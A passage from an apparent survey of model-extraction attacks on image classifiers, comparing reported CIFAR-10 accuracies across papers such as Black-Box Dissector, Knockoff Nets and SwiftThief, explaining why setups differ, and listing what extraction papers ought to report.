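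The attacks may also have started from different weights. The ensemble's networks were pretrained, but *Black-Box Dissector* describes its substitute as "trained from scratch for each iteration". This could mean that the substitute started from random weights, or only that the attacker discarded the previous round's training. The second reading is more likely because, with 30,000 hard labels, its best copy distinguished 200 bird species with 44.43% accuracy, which would be surprising without pretraining on other photographs. But the researchers may have handled CIFAR-10 differently.

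There are several smaller differences:

- *Black-Box Dissector* does not mention a validation set, so its copies may have trained on all 30,000 labelled images, compared with 27,000 for the ensemble.
- The ensemble trained without weight decay, while Black-Box Dissector used it on CIFAR-10. Against the version of Black-Box Dissector with doubled weight decay (0.89×), the ensemble's lead is only 1.4 points.
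- Black-Box Dissector shrank the photographs to CIFAR-10's size. Jindal and colleagues applied "model-specific transformations", so their substitutes may have trained on larger versions of the images.
- The 83.06% is the highest of the five ensemble results for CIFAR-10, which range from 81.59% upwards. Choosing the best version after seeing the test results favours the new attack slightly, though even the lowest figure is above 80.47%.

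The ActiveThief baselines also differ from the original method. *Black-Box Dissector* made every attack select images in stages, reaching totals of 100, 200, 500, 800, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 queries. The last stage therefore supplied a third of all the images. With the same budget, ActiveThief's own procedure would choose only 2,100 images in each of its ten rounds. The uneven schedule may have put selection rules at a disadvantage, because their early choices relied on a substitute trained on very few images.

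### The same attack in different hands

The accuracy reported for Knockoff Nets depends heavily on the set-up. With soft labels and ImageNet photographs, Atli and colleagues obtained a copy with 88.2% accuracy, while Lee and colleagues obtained 56.12%. Atli and colleagues used more than three times as many queries and a deeper substitute. This 32-point difference is larger than any attack's lead over Knockoff Nets in the table, the largest being SwiftThief's 23.6 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

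The number of queries and the type of label cannot explain all of this variation. Lee and colleagues' copy, trained on soft labels, was 18 points less accurate than the Knockoff Nets copy in *Black-Box Dissector*, trained on hard labels. Both used 30,000 ImageNet photographs. Soft labels usually produce more accurate copies, so the gap is probably due to differences in starting weights, image size or training settings.

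Comparing rows from different studies can easily mislead. SwiftThief with hard labels (67.70%) appears worse than Knockoff Nets with hard labels in *Black-Box Dissector* (74.44%), although SwiftThief easily beat Knockoff Nets when Lee and colleagues ran both with soft labels. A comparison within one study is the safest evidence that one attack is better than another, but it still depends on how carefully the researchers tuned the older attack.

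Defence papers also reuse figures. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compare their detector with the EDM defence using Knockoff Nets accuracies of 85.39% without EDM and 68.5% with it, both of which they credit to the original EDM paper. This confirms that the matching EDM results in MISLEADER and D-ADD come from the same earlier experiment. Subtracting 68.5% from the undefended 87.11% in the D-ADD paper would overstate the effect of EDM by 1.7 points, because the undefended copy in the original experiment reached only 85.39%.

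### Which attacks are comparable

The comparison rule of Oliynyk and colleagues, described earlier, requires both attackers to have the same knowledge. It gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ categories, based on four kinds of query data, three kinds of output (labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients), and whether the substitute's architecture matches the target's. A quarter of them contain no papers, and more than half contain at most three.

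This rule doesn't require the number of queries or the accuracy to match. These measure an attack's efficiency and success, and researchers can report them for any attack. But changing what the attacker knows can change the attack itself. For example, an attacker who had real photographs would have no reason to use a data-free attack.

In the main table, the rule separates results obtained with CINIC-10, whose images show the target's own classes, from those obtained with ImageNet, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. It also separates soft-label results from hard-label ones. Army of Thieves belongs partly to both architecture categories, because one of its five networks matches the target and the other four do not.

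However, the rule is not strict enough. One category covers attacks that use non-problem-domain images, hard labels and a substitute with the target's architecture. It includes Black-Box Dissector at 0.88×, SwiftThief at 0.72×, and four Knockoff Nets results at 0.81×, 0.76×, 0.71× and 0.57×. The Knockoff Nets results alone differ by up to 0.24×.

Pretraining is one likely reason. Oliynyk and colleagues regard it as part of the attacker's knowledge but leave it out of their categories because so many papers do not report it. The rule also treats all pools of non-problem-domain data alike, whether they contain a few classes or a thousand.

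Relative accuracy, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's, does not remove the effect of the target either. It would be a fair correction if copies lost the same proportion of accuracy against every target. But Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate targets tended to be harder to copy among models built to perform well, and this tendency was reversed among the weaker models published with security research. The known target accuracies in the main table run from 91.56% to 97.14%, so this problem is smaller here than in papers with poorly trained targets. Zhang and colleagues mention two recent papers whose CIFAR-10 targets had 79% and 77% accuracy.

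Adversarial example results are even harder to compare, because the largest permitted change to a pixel ranges from 0.01 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the 12 papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues list. Black-Box Dissector and Army of Thieves can be compared, since both use the same algorithm and a limit of 0.03. With ResNet-34 substitutes, 76.63% of the adversarial examples transferred for Black-Box Dissector and 97.64% for Army of Thieves, even though the Army of Thieves copy was less accurate. One possible reason is that the Army of Thieves target and copy may have shared ImageNet starting weights, but Jindal and colleagues do not state whether their target was pretrained.

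### What a paper must report

Readers can compare results only if they know what the attacker had and how the researchers measured success. Most of the following items come from the recommendations of Oliynyk and colleagues. The last three address problems in the CIFAR-10 results above.

1. The architecture of the target and the substitute, and whether each started from pretrained weights. If the attacker is not supposed to know the target's architecture, the substitute should have a different one.
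2. The target's accuracy on the full, unmodified test set. Without it, a substitute's accuracy is hard to interpret.
3. The pool, including any overlap with the target's classes or images, and any other data used to train a generator or similar model.
4. The exact output of the target, such as hard labels, a few top probabilities or all of them.
5. The total number of queries, including those for validation images and altered copies.
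6. The substitute's accuracy and its agreement with the target. None of the survey's three measures of success (accuracy, agreement and transfer of adversarial examples) appears in all 47 papers.
7. The effect of each part of the attack, tested separately. For an ensemble, this includes the result for a single substitute.
8. The source of each baseline figure. Researchers should make clear whether they ran an earlier attack themselves or copied its result, and they should tune it as carefully as their own.
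9. The number of runs and the spread between them, for the baselines as well as the new attack.
10. The size of the images given to each network, and the training settings. With small images such as CIFAR-10's, enlarging or shrinking the pool can change what a pretrained network detects.

The four Knockoff Nets results of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements. They cover two pools and both kinds of label against one target, and the paper gives accuracy and agreement for each result, along with the image size and training settings. They mainly lack repeated runs.
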